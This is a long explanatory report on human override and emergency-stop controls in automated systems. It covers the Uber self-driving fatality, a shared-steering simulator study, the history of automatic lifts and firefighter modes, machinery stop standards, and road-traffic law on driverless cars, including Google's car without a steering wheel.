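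According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was more than 100 metres away. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

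The software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to prevent sudden stops for false alarms, and was relying on the driver to step in. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking for when Uber's system was driving. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez, who had been looking down, reached for the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg and braked just after.

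The alert came far too late for anyone to go through the stages of a takeover, but an attentive driver would not have needed it. At 70 km/h a car can stop in about 25 metres once the brakes are fully on, so a driver who saw Herzberg only three seconds before the impact and took two seconds to react would have slowed a great deal. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

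### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop monitoring automation. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

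Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator is the nearest person to the accident and so the easiest to blame, even if they had little control over what the machine did. Elish's main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France 447.

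An obvious reply is that Vasquez had plenty of control. Uber was paying her to watch the road, the controls worked, and she could have prevented the crash by doing her job. Like a drunk driver, she was also responsible because of an earlier choice, since people decide whether to look at a phone. On this view, calling her a crumple zone excuses negligence.

The reply correctly shows that Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but Elish's argument is also about who escapes blame. Uber designed a job that people are known to do badly, removed the second person who might have noticed, and wrote software that relied on the operator to intervene but didn't alert her when she needed to. It is possible to blame both Vasquez and Uber, as the NTSB did. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the prosecution much better than the investigation.

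It applies more clearly to a Level 2 owner who is watching the road and gets half a second's warning. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people blame drivers of partly automated cars even for crashes they could not have prevented.

### Sharing the steering wheel

Takeovers happen under traded control, in which the driver and the automation take turns steering. Some researchers would rather avoid takeovers by having both steer all the time. In haptic shared control, the automation turns the wheel with a motor while the driver holds it, and the car follows the combined force. If the automation steers left, the driver feels the wheel pull left and can follow or resist.

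The Boeing 777 similarly pushes back against a pilot who banks too steeply. The driver always knows how the automation is steering and keeps some feel for the road. But the driver can never let go, and the two may steer against each other. Automation strong enough to overpower the driver would have the same fault as the original MCAS.

George and colleagues compared the two arrangements in a driving simulator. Their 24 participants were aged 23 to 36 and mostly from a Dutch university. Wearing virtual reality headsets, they steered along a country road and overtook slower vehicles amid oncoming traffic. The car's speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and there were no pedals. Each person drove once by hand and then eight times with automation, four times with each arrangement.

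Under traded control, the automation gave up control as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the steering wheel. On an ordinary-sized wheel, that takes about the force needed to hold up a small apple. Once the torque had stayed below this threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually took over again.

On every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected them. The driver had to intervene to prevent a crash. The researchers had told participants that the automation might make dangerous mistakes, so they were more prepared than most drivers.

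Drivers with shared control reacted faster, kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist, and used less force on the wheel. Afterwards they tended to say that they had more control, understood the car better, and felt more as if they were working together with it. They felt about equally responsible under both arrangements, perhaps because the researchers had told them that they were.

The difference in reaction time is partly due to how it was measured. Reaction time was measured until the driver began to push against the automation under shared control, but until the driver took authority from it under traded control. The larger safety margin is better evidence because it didn't depend on these endpoints. George and colleagues left out the audible warnings that a real traded system might give, so their experiment doesn't show that shared control is better in general.

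Drivers reacted faster in the arrangement that made them feel more in control. But once the researchers adjusted for the arrangement and the other measurements, drives with slower reactions got higher ratings for control, the opposite of what they had predicted. They considered whether confident drivers had become complacent, but that should have made reactions slower under shared control, and it didn't. They also suggest that drivers who react late have to make a bigger correction, which may make them feel more in control.

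This link could also be due to chance. George and colleagues tested 15 predicted links between what drivers felt and what they did, and this was one of only two statistically significant results. With that many tests, one false positive would not be surprising. Even so, the experiment does not support the idea that people who feel in control are the ones who will react in time. It therefore does not support the confidence of the Tesla users who, in the interviews that Suryana and colleagues analysed, felt safe because they could take over quickly.

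The other significant result was the only one that went as predicted. The less the driver and the automation steered against each other, the more the driver felt that the car understood them. The car was following a path that the researchers had recorded in advance and had no understanding of the driver. A manufacturer could probably make a car feel cooperative by tuning the motor in the steering wheel, without making the car any more responsive to what the driver wants.

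## Lifts and industrial machines: the emergency stop after the operator has gone

Lifts went through the change that cars are going through now. In the early twentieth century a lift in a busy building had an operator who opened and closed the doors, controlled the speed and tried to stop level with the floor. Today passengers do the whole job by pressing a button. According to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017), the economist James Bessen found that lift operator was the only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census that automation had since eliminated.

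### Automatic lifts before passengers accepted them

Operatorless lifts were invented long before they caught on. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the historian Lee Gray, describes an 1886 patent for a lift with two buttons, one for up and one for down. The user had to hold a button until the car arrived, and the car stopped if they let go. Five years later Andrew Coyle designed a lift with one button for each floor, which the passenger pressed only once. The passenger's weight on the car floor also disabled the buttons on the landings, so nobody outside could move an occupied lift.

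Early automatic lifts answered one call at a time, which suited private houses. In 1925 engineers at Otis, the lift manufacturer, designed a system that stored calls and picked up everyone going the same way. The sales pitch was partly about saving wages. Gray (2023) quotes an Otis representative who told building owners in 1927 that two lifts running day and night needed four operators, at a cost of about $4,000 a year. A writer of the time praised the automatic lift because it "never loafs in the hallways".

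Passengers were less keen on driverless lifts. Gray told New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) that people would walk into an early one, then walk straight out to find the operator. Even in lifts that could stop themselves at the right floor, someone often stayed inside to press the buttons and work the doors. In 1931 Popular Science described the Empire State Building's 58 new lifts as electrical robots, but the building still employed 100 operators in 1963.

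Technical limits as well as fear delayed the change to self-service lifts. The self-service lifts that Otis sold in the 1920s had no powered doors, and Gray suggests that the door mechanisms of the time may not have been safe without an attendant. When Otis later installed an electronic system in an office building in Evanston, Illinois, it said that self-service was now practical in busy offices for the first time, according to Time's *Goods & Services*. The system cost only 2.5% more to install than lifts with operators. The first new office building with this generation of self-service lifts was the Atlantic Refining Company's in Dallas, which opened in 1950, according to Southeastern Architecture (2011).

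### Did the 1945 strike end the job?

A popular story attributes the switch to driverless lifts to a strike by New York's lift operators in September 1945. According to New Hampshire Public Radio, the city ground to a halt and lost $100 million in taxes. Gizmodo goes further and says that driverless lifts then replaced the old ones, eliminating the operator's job for good.

Freeman, in *Working Class New York*, lists the strike among the main events of the period and says that it tied up Manhattan. *Lift Workers' Strike* (Timaru Herald, 1945) reports that thousands of people were still unable to work on the fifth day, although the two sides had just agreed to arbitration. But labour historians have been interested in it for other reasons. Parziale (2021) treats it as a show of solidarity between different groups of workers, which alarmed employers and helped bring about the Taft-Hartley Act,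 a 1947 law that restricted unions.

The employment figures don't fit the popular claim that the strike ended the lift operator's job. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) reproduces a news report in which a union president, Thomas Shortman, counted 35,000 operators in New York in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. So the job was still common five years after the strike, and most of the decline came once automatic lifts could handle office crowds. Shortman's figures are round numbers, but they would have to be very wrong for the claim to hold. The job had also survived an earlier strike by New York's operators, in 1920.

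The strike may still have persuaded some owners that depending on operators was risky, but they had a good financial reason to automate anyway. The Empire State Building's managers expected to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and recover it within five years by dismissing 65 operators, a saving of about $6,000 a year per operator.

### What replaced the operator

Buttons replaced the operator's lever, but the operator had also kept the doors from closing on people. Manufacturers fitted the doors with rubber edges that made them reverse on contact, and with light beams that also reversed them. Otis then sold doors that sensed a person electronically and reversed without touching the person, according to an advertisement in The Hong Kong & Far East Builder. The Pessimists Archive preserves a 1957 complaint by a newspaper columnist who would rather have put a hand in a bear trap than in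 an automatic lift door.

Operators also told people what to do. In 1954 Westinghouse fitted a lift in New York with a recorded voice that asked passengers to press a floor button or let go of the door. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* recounts how a writer from The New Yorker tried it. Pressing the red emergency button stopped the car, and the voice explained that pulling the button out would release it. If the machinery stopped by itself, the voice told passengers to ring the alarm bell for the engineer. Passengers could also talk to an engineer through a loudspeaker, as they would through the emergency telephone in a modern lift.

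Owners expected to need the voice only for a while. They also kept operators in some fully automatic lifts until tenants no longer seemed afraid to press the buttons themselves.

The operator's presence was harder to replace. According to another cutting in the Pessimists Archive, the president of a 4,000-member Chicago union argued in 1953 that operators protected tenants from assault and robbery, and pointed out that they carried badges and had some police powers. The union had jobs to defend, but some passengers felt the same way. Ten years later, some young women in New York refused to get into an empty lift and waited until half a dozen people were inside. Some buildings put in cameras so that the doorman could watch the lifts. The police had no figures showing that automatic lifts had increased crime, so operators may have done more to make people feel safe than to protect them.

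### Who can still stop a lift

Otis's 1925 designs show which controls the engineers thought passengers should have. The version with an operator had a safety switch that stopped the car, and an emergency switch behind glass that let the lift run with its doors open in a fire. The version without an operator gave passengers the safety switch but not the emergency switch, according to Elevator World.

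The American safety code for lifts, ASME A17.1, has since removed most passengers' access to the stop switch as well. In an ordinary enclosed passenger lift, the switch must now require a key or sit behind a locked cover. Many older lifts still have the red button, because states and cities adopt the code at different times and often exempt existing equipment.

The usual explanation is that people misused the switch. Pranksters stopped lifts for fun, and an attacker could use it to trap a victim between floors, the kind of crime the Chicago union had warned about. Stopping also rarely helps a frightened passenger, because a car between floors has no exit, and someone who forces the doors and tries to climb out can fall down the shaft. Automatic brakes already deal with a car that goes too fast. Passengers keep the door-open button, the alarm and the telephone, but they can't halt the car.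 Similarly, a robotaxi passenger can send a stop request, but the machine carries out the stop.

#### The firefighters' key

Firefighters regained their switch in a much better form. The American code divides the lifts' firefighter mode into two phases. In the first, a key switch in the lobby or a smoke detector sends every lift in the group straight to a set floor, where the doors open and stay open. If the smoke is on that floor, the lifts go to a different one. This gets passengers out and stops the lifts from taking anyone to the fire.

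In the second phase, a firefighter turns a key inside the car. The lift then ignores calls from the landings and goes only where the firefighter sends it. When it arrives, the doors stay shut until the firefighter holds down the door-open button, and they close again if the firefighter lets go before they are fully open. A firefighter who sees smoke through the gap can therefore shut the doors by letting go. To leave, the firefighter holds down the door-close button. The lift also ignores any door sensor that smoke could trigger, and a "hold" position on the key switch keeps the car at the floor while the crew is away.

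The 1886 lift also moved only while someone pressed a button, but the firefighter has much less to do than its user did, because the automation still controls the speed and lines the car up with the floor. The key lets firefighters decide what they are better placed to judge, such as where to go and whether it is safe to open the doors. This arrangement works because firefighters have the key and have practised using it, and because the controls are much the same from one building to the next.

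#### Do door-close buttons do anything?

Many people believe that a lift's door-close button is fake, and in the United States this is often nearly true for ordinary passengers. The accessibility standards of the Americans with Disabilities Act require the doors to stay fully open for at least three seconds when someone inside has chosen that floor, and require that people waiting on a landing get enough time to reach the car. The button can't shorten these minimum times. If the owner has set the doors to close as soon as the minimum is up, pressing the button makes no difference, and some owners leave it disconnected.

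But the door-close button works in the firefighters' mode, and it may work for everyone in a building where the doors normally stay open longer. A passenger can't easily tell whether it works, since the doors soon close either way. A passenger who is wrong about it loses a few seconds at most, whereas the sailors on the McCain were wrong about a red button that could probably have prevented the collision.

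### The emergency stop on factory machines

Anyone can start an American lift by pressing a button, but only someone with a key can stop it. Factories do nearly the opposite. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. So only one person at a time can run the machine, but anyone at a control position can stop it.

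Both arrangements make sense. A press or a robot arm is usually dangerous because it moves, so stopping it helps, but people in a lift need the lift to move so they can reach the way out.

Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, the button is red on a yellow background and usually has a wide head that a person can hit with the palm. It overrides every other function in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with other protective features, such as a means of freeing someone who is trapped. The button latches when pressed, and the machine stays stopped until someone releases that same button by hand.

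Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine. Suppose a worker's sleeve catches in a roller and a colleague hits the stop. If the button sprang back by itself, or if releasing it restarted the roller, the next person to touch the controls could pull the worker in. Someone therefore has to release the button and then give a separate command to start the machine.

The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to back up other protection, such as guards, and not replace it. This is sensible because a stop button helps only if someone notices the danger and presses the button in time. The Regulation does not require an emergency stop on hand-held machines, or on machines where it would not reduce the risk.

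### Three ways to stop a robot arm

Cutting the power can be a slow or dangerous way to stop a machine. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a 10-kilogram metal casting sideways at 2 metres per second when someone presses the emergency stop button.

A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. Springs then clamp the joint brakes, which electricity had been holding open. If the brakes take a tenth of a second to grip, the casting coasts about 20 centimetres before it starts to slow, and a freely falling object would drop about 5 centimetres in that time. Each joint brakes at its own rate, so the arm may swing away from its planned path.

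A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the arm and cuts the power once it has stopped. If the motors slow it at 10 metres per second squared, the arm stops in 0.2 seconds and travels 20 centimetres along its planned path. In this example, if the power had been cut immediately, the arm would only have started braking by that point.

In a category 2 stop the motors slow the arm in the same way, but the power stays on so they can hold it in position. This is useful for a short pause because the arm can resume from where it stopped. But a fault could make the arm move while someone is reaching past it, so IEC 60204-1 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. The Machinery Regulation allows a stop with the power on for operational reasons, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

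A big advantage of category 0 is that it works even if the motors or their electronics have failed. If a faulty motor controller made the arm move out of control, the same controller may not be able to slow it down. Designers can combine the two categories by starting a category 1 stop and cutting the power anyway if the arm hasn't stopped within a set time.

The casting also has to stay in the gripper. An electromagnet drops it as soon as the current stops, and a suction cup drops it soon after the pump stops if air leaks in. The Machinery Regulation requires that a machine not drop anything it is holding, even when the power fails. The designer might use jaws held closed by a spring, or a valve that traps the vacuum. The Regulation also allows some circuits, such as those that hold parts, to stay live after the rest of the machine is isolated, as long as the designer takes special steps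 to protect the operator.

### Robots that fall over without power

Brakes can hold a robot arm bolted to the floor, but a robot walking on two legs stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If an emergency stop cuts their power, the robot falls. A robot 1.7 metres tall that toppled like a rigid pole would hit the floor with its head moving at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). A real robot would probably fold at the knees and hit less hard, but the person who pressed the button may be standing beside it.

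A category 1 stop suits such a robot better, because the robot can crouch or sit down under power before switching off. But this takes longer and needs the balancing software to work, and a fault in that software may be why someone pressed the button. Standing still with the motors on would be a category 2 stop, which the standard doesn't accept as an emergency stop.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, deals mostly with arms, which can be held still by brakes. ISO has therefore been preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

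The Machinery Regulation has no special stopping requirements for legged robots. An emergency stop has to halt the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", but stopping a walking robot quickly can make it fall. A loss of power must not create a hazard either, which is difficult to ensure if the battery fails mid-step. A manufacturer could reserve enough energy for the robot to sit down, but until that works reliably, the safest solution is to keep people further away than the robot can fall.

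### What EU law requires of autonomous mobile machines

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Some older guides give the date as 14 January because the EU corrected it after they were written, as a table from IBF Solutions shows. Shops can keep selling machines that were on the market before the regulation applies. The new rules explicitly cover machines that work by themselves, such as robot lawnmowers, according to Heute's *Mähroboter*. They don't cover cars, which have their own approval law.

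Under the Regulation, the manufacturer of an autonomous mobile machine can't rely on a bystander to stop it by pressing a button. The general rules on stopping, including the one about emergency stops, do not apply to the machine's travel. Instead, the machine must be able to slow down, stop and stay still safely at every speed, load and slope it is meant for. It must also either work inside an enclosed, protected area or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles near it, and the risk assessment may call for both.

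Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person check on it from a distance without watching it constantly. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not be able to operate.

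The machine must alert the supervisor to danger, and its control system must carry out the safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. This limits the damage a confused supervisor can do, but it also means the supervisor can make up for a sensor that fails to detect someone only by noticing and stopping the machine in time.

#### The dispute over AI safety systems

An EU law in force since 27 July 2026 changed the rules for machines that use AI for safety. The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the aim is to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules, and that the Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full.

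Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that this leaves a gap in workers' protection. In its hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a pedestrian it should brake for, so the driver has to slam on the brakes. Afterwards, no record shows what went wrong.

The article overstates the gap when it says the Regulation has no equivalent obligations specific to AI. The Regulation requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to stay within their defined task and area, to let people correct them at all times, and to keep data for a year on the safety decisions their software makes. But the data are only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine complies with the law, so this rule would give the forklift driver and the driver's safety representative no right to see them.

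## Laws that required a human override: the Vienna Convention and Google's car without a steering wheel

The Machinery Regulation leaves cars to other laws, and until recently lawmakers wrote nearly all of those laws on the assumption that every car had a driver. When companies began building cars to run without one, lawmakers had to decide what the old rules about drivers meant and which to keep.

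### The driver's duty to be in control

The best-known of these rules are in the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty usually called the Vienna Convention. Countries that join must bring their own traffic rules into line with it. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control his vehicle or to guide his animals". Article 13 adds that drivers must keep their vehicle under control in all circumstances, so that they can take proper care and perform any manoeuvre required of them.

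The 1968 Vienna Convention counts someone who leads cattle or rides a horse along a road as a driver. A horse can see a ditch and avoid it by itself, so a driver could be in control without causing every movement. The treaty still required a human driver who was fit to drive and knew how.

Neither article mentions a steering wheel, though it is hard to see how a driver could perform every manoeuvre without one.

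The duty of control was in question well before anyone sold a driverless car. By 2013 people were asking whether it allowed modern driver assistance, and the international carmakers' association, OICA, proposed new wording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic*. A car that brakes by itself because the driver has not noticed a lorry acts without the driver's command. The driver can still control it only if they could have stopped it from braking.

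In 2014 Germany, Italy, France, Belgium and Austria submitted an amendment to the Vienna Convention. IOL points out that Germany's premium carmakers depended on selling the most advanced features, so they had a lot to lose if the treaty restricted those features. The amendment came into force on 23 March 2016.

This amendment gave carmakers two ways to comply, according to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*, which reprints an announcement by UNECE, the UN commission that looks after the treaty. A system was acceptable if it conformed to the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver could override it or switch it off. The treaty therefore required an override only for systems that no UN regulation covered, although people often describe the amendment as requiring one for all automation. The requirement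 was reasonable, because the driver may be the only safeguard when nobody has written technical rules for a system.

The amendment kept the requirement for a driver, and even experts were unsure how much automation it allowed. In its *WG2 conclusions/recommendations on road safety*, an EU working group judged the amended treaty good enough for the systems about to reach the market. But the group wanted governments to confirm that the treaty covered Levels 3 and 4 as long as a driver could take control, which left out cars with nobody in them.

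### Article 34 bis: a driver by legal fiction

In 2018 the UN's road safety forum passed a resolution on the safe use of automated vehicles, according to UN News' *UN resolution paves way for mass use of driverless cars* (2018). The resolution was not binding, but two years later eight governments, including those of France, Russia and Sweden, proposed a binding change in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). The result, Article 34 bis, took effect on 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch government's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*.

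Under Article 34 bis, the requirement for a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules in force in the country and with the country's own law on how such vehicles operate. The article does not require a steering wheel, an override or a passenger.

Lawyers use "deemed" to treat something as true whether or not it is. A deemed driver can't do any of the other things the law expects of drivers, such as getting out after a crash to help the injured, and each country must decide who should carry out these duties. The amendment applies only in the territory of the country whose rules the vehicle meets, so no government has to admit driverless cars because its neighbour has.

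The UK Department for Transport told Parliament in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) that the treaty had always been flexible enough for automated vehicles and that the new article merely made this clear. That reading is strained because the treaty defines a driver as a person. It could work for a vehicle that somebody supervises from a control room, but it is much harder to apply to one that nobody is watching.

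### The UK's "user-in-charge"

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the duties that a deemed driver can't perform. Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. A company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible for how the vehicle drives.

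The Act separates journeys with a "user-in-charge" from journeys without one. A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it while the automation drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, this person is generally immune from prosecution. They still have a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

The immunity can end during a journey. If the car issues a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request, the user-in-charge has a set period to take over. After that, the law treats them as the driver whether or not they have touched the wheel. Whether this is fair depends on the length of the period, because some people in the takeover experiments needed far longer than the average.

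On a journey with no user-in-charge, everyone in the vehicle is a passenger. A licensed operator has to oversee the trip and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

The Act therefore requires manual controls only on journeys where a person must be ready to take over, since nobody can be in a position to control a car that has no controls. It also helps prevent the moral crumple zone that Elish described, because a person who is not driving does not take the blame for it. Much still depends on the detailed regulations that the Act left ministers to write.

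### EU and UN rules for vehicles with no driver's seat

In the EU, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before a company can sell it. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, set out how to approve fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that only the automation can drive and "dual mode" vehicles, which have a driver's seat so that a person can also drive them. The vehicles had to keep to a predefined area, a fixed route or a car park, and manufacturers could initially register no more than 1,500 cars of one type a year.

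The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted worldwide rules for automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. An auditor must check how the manufacturer manages safety, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles after selling them. Each vehicle must record data that investigators can use.

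The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they still make sense for vehicles without traditional controls. GlobalAutoRegs lists crash protection for one new category of vehicle as unfinished, and the experts concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots might need categories of their own.

Countries adopted the same text under two agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The 1958 agreement has 62 members, and a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. An American company can therefore follow the UN rules at home and still need a separate approval to sell its cars in Europe.

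Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected this in about a month, while a forum official told AFP it would be January 2027. January is more likely for the 1958 agreement. A United Nations notice (2026) shows that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and members then have six months to object.

These rules replace a requirement for a device with a requirement for evidence of competent driving. An inspector can see at a glance whether a car has a brake pedal, but needs a lot of data and expertise to judge whether an ADS drives as well as a competent person. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation (FIA), is rightly cautious in welcoming the regulations as a beginning rather than a final validation of the technology.

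### Why Google took out the steering wheel

Google decided to leave out the steering wheel after seeing some of its own employees stop watching the road in its self-driving cars. In late 2012 it lent the cars to employees for their motorway commutes. They promised in writing to watch the road the whole time and knew that a camera was filming them. One employee fell asleep, and within weeks the recordings showed another turning round to look for his laptop on the back seat, to charge his phone, while the car was doing 65 mph.

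The engineers decided that a car that drives so well that its driver relaxes can't also rely on that driver, which is very close to Bainbridge's argument. They could instead have tried to make people pay attention, as makers of Level 2 systems do.

In May 2014 Google unveiled a small two-seat prototype with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Passengers had one button to start the trip and another to stop the car, which could not go faster than 25 mph. Fortune (2016) reported that Google hoped to have self-driving cars on the market by 2020.

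Testing rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which took effect in September 2014, required a test driver who could take physical control immediately. Google therefore fitted temporary steering wheels and pedals to its prototypes before driving them on Californian roads.

### The licensed-driver rule and people who cannot drive

The DMV's rules for the public were stricter than Google had hoped. Its December 2015 draft required a steering wheel and a human driver ready to take over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016). The driver would have needed a licence. The DMV put off rules for cars with no driver until it knew more about their safety.

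Blind and disabled people objected to this at the DMV's public hearings. Some of them can never get a driving licence and are among the people who would gain most from a self-driving car. The draft would have let them use one only with a licensed person beside them, as they already do with ordinary cars.

Laws requiring a human who could take over would have ruled out trips like the one Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, took in October 2015. He rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. Texas did not require a test driver.

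The objection is stronger against requiring a licence than against requiring a steering wheel. A blind passenger can ride in a car with a steering wheel, as passengers do in most robotaxis now, as long as the law does not require a qualified person to sit behind it. The objection also assumes that the car is safe enough to carry someone who can't intervene. If it is not, a rule that lets blind people ride alone does not help them. The objection does show that caution has a drawback, mostly for people who have no other way to travel alone. The DMV could easily miss this drawback, because accident reports do not record trips that people never take.

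Removing the wheel does not make a car accessible either. A passenger who can't see still has to find the stop button, which is another reason to make it possible to find by touch.

### What NHTSA could and could not waive

Even if California had dropped its demands, Google would have had to deal with federal law. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) and need no approval before selling them. NHTSA tests cars and takes action against any that fail. In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how those standards applied to a car that no human could drive. Google told the agency the answer was extremely important for the project, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016).

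The standards define a driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. In its reply of 4 February 2016, NHTSA (2016) noted that nobody in Google's car could meet this definition, and that even a passenger who found the steering control and sat behind it would be unable to drive. The agency therefore agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver, reasoning that the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" did the driving.

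Newspapers treated this as a victory for Google. Steve Crowe (2016), in *Google Self-Driving Cars Are Legal Drivers, U.S. Rules*, thought it possible that no passenger would need a licence. But NHTSA was interpreting equipment rules, and the states decide who needs a licence.

Calling the software the driver also left some requirements unmet. The standard for brakes requires that the driver work them "by means of a foot control", which software cannot do. Google argued that its system could brake just as well electronically, and NHTSA did not dispute this. But an agency can use an interpretation only to explain what a rule means, not to contradict its plain words, even when the result would be sensible. The standard for lights posed the same problem, because it requires that a person be able to cancel the indicators by hand and switch the headlamps with a simple movement of a hand or foot.

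Other rules were worded flexibly enough to allow the car, but NHTSA had no way to test whether it complied. A mirror has to show the driver a certain area behind the car. NHTSA accepted that Google could send this view to the software, but it had no procedure for checking what the software could detect. The agency tests electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, by turning the steering wheel through set angles, which Google's car lacked. For windscreen wipers, it would first have to consider whether a car that no human can drive needs them.

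NHTSA also confirmed, at Google's request, that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel. The brake pedal was therefore a more direct obstacle under American law than the wheel. NHTSA suggested that Google apply for an exemption while the agency worked on changing the rules, and other companies later applied for exemptions.

### Would passengers make the car less safe?

Google told NHTSA that it did not want to give passengers any controls because it believed its system would consistently make the best decisions and worried that passengers might try to override them. It applied this reasoning even to the indicators and headlamps.

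Google argued to NHTSA that a steering wheel would be harmful because people would intervene when they shouldn't. Its tests with employees do not really support this argument, since they showed that people fail to intervene when they should, which makes a wheel less useful rather than harmful. Google may have been right about the harm too, but NHTSA recorded it in its letter only as a concern and mentioned no evidence.

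There is a decent theoretical case for leaving out the steering wheel. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 trips, while a nervous passenger intervenes for no good reason once in 1,000. Even if passengers caught every software mistake, 100 out of every 101 interventions would be wrong, and that share would rise as the software improved.

But that doesn't settle whether the controls do more harm than good, because a mistaken intervention may be much less serious than the crash that a correct one prevents. How serious the mistake is depends on what the control lets the passenger do. A passenger who needlessly grabs the wheel at 65 mph may kill people, while one who needlessly asks the car to pull over will usually just be late. The argument against a steering wheel is therefore much stronger than the argument against a stop button, which Google's prototype did have.

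NHTSA did not say whether it agreed with Google. The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, disagreed with Google and published a reply called "NHTSA's, Google's War on Drivers" a week after the letter, according to the group's *NHTSA Tells Google Computers can Qualify as Drivers*.

### California changes its mind

Google's car project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. The following year, before California relaxed its rules, Waymo retired the small prototypes and concentrated on minivans, which kept their steering wheels and pedals and so met the federal standards.

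California's new rules, which took effect in April 2018, allowed companies to test cars with nobody inside and to offer them to the public, provided that a remote operator could communicate with the car. The manufacturer also had to certify that the car met the federal standards or had an exemption from them, so a car without a brake pedal still needed NHTSA's permission.

### The 2019 consultation

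NHTSA began to consider changing the standards themselves. In *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), it asked the public how to deal with vehicles that have ordinary seating but no manual controls. It considered compulsory manual controls an unnecessary restriction and expense for a vehicle that no human would ever drive.

The agency did, however, revisit the reasons for requiring the brake to be a pedal. A foot brake lets the driver slow down with both hands on the wheel, and drivers who change cars always know where to find it. Before power brakes, it also mattered that a leg could push much harder than an arm. Power brakes have largely removed this last reason, and the other two apply only when somebody is steering.

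NHTSA described four options for a rule that requires a manual control. It could keep the requirement for every vehicle, including those with no use for the control, or remove it altogether. It could also exempt only vehicles without manual controls, or give them a different requirement that serves the same purpose. The last option is the most interesting for the brake, because a driverless car still has to stop, and a rule could specify how well it must stop without requiring a foot control.

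It also warned that old equipment may have gained new uses. NHTSA originally required wing mirrors for driving, but people in a parked car also use them to check for traffic before opening a door, and passengers in a driverless car still need to do that.

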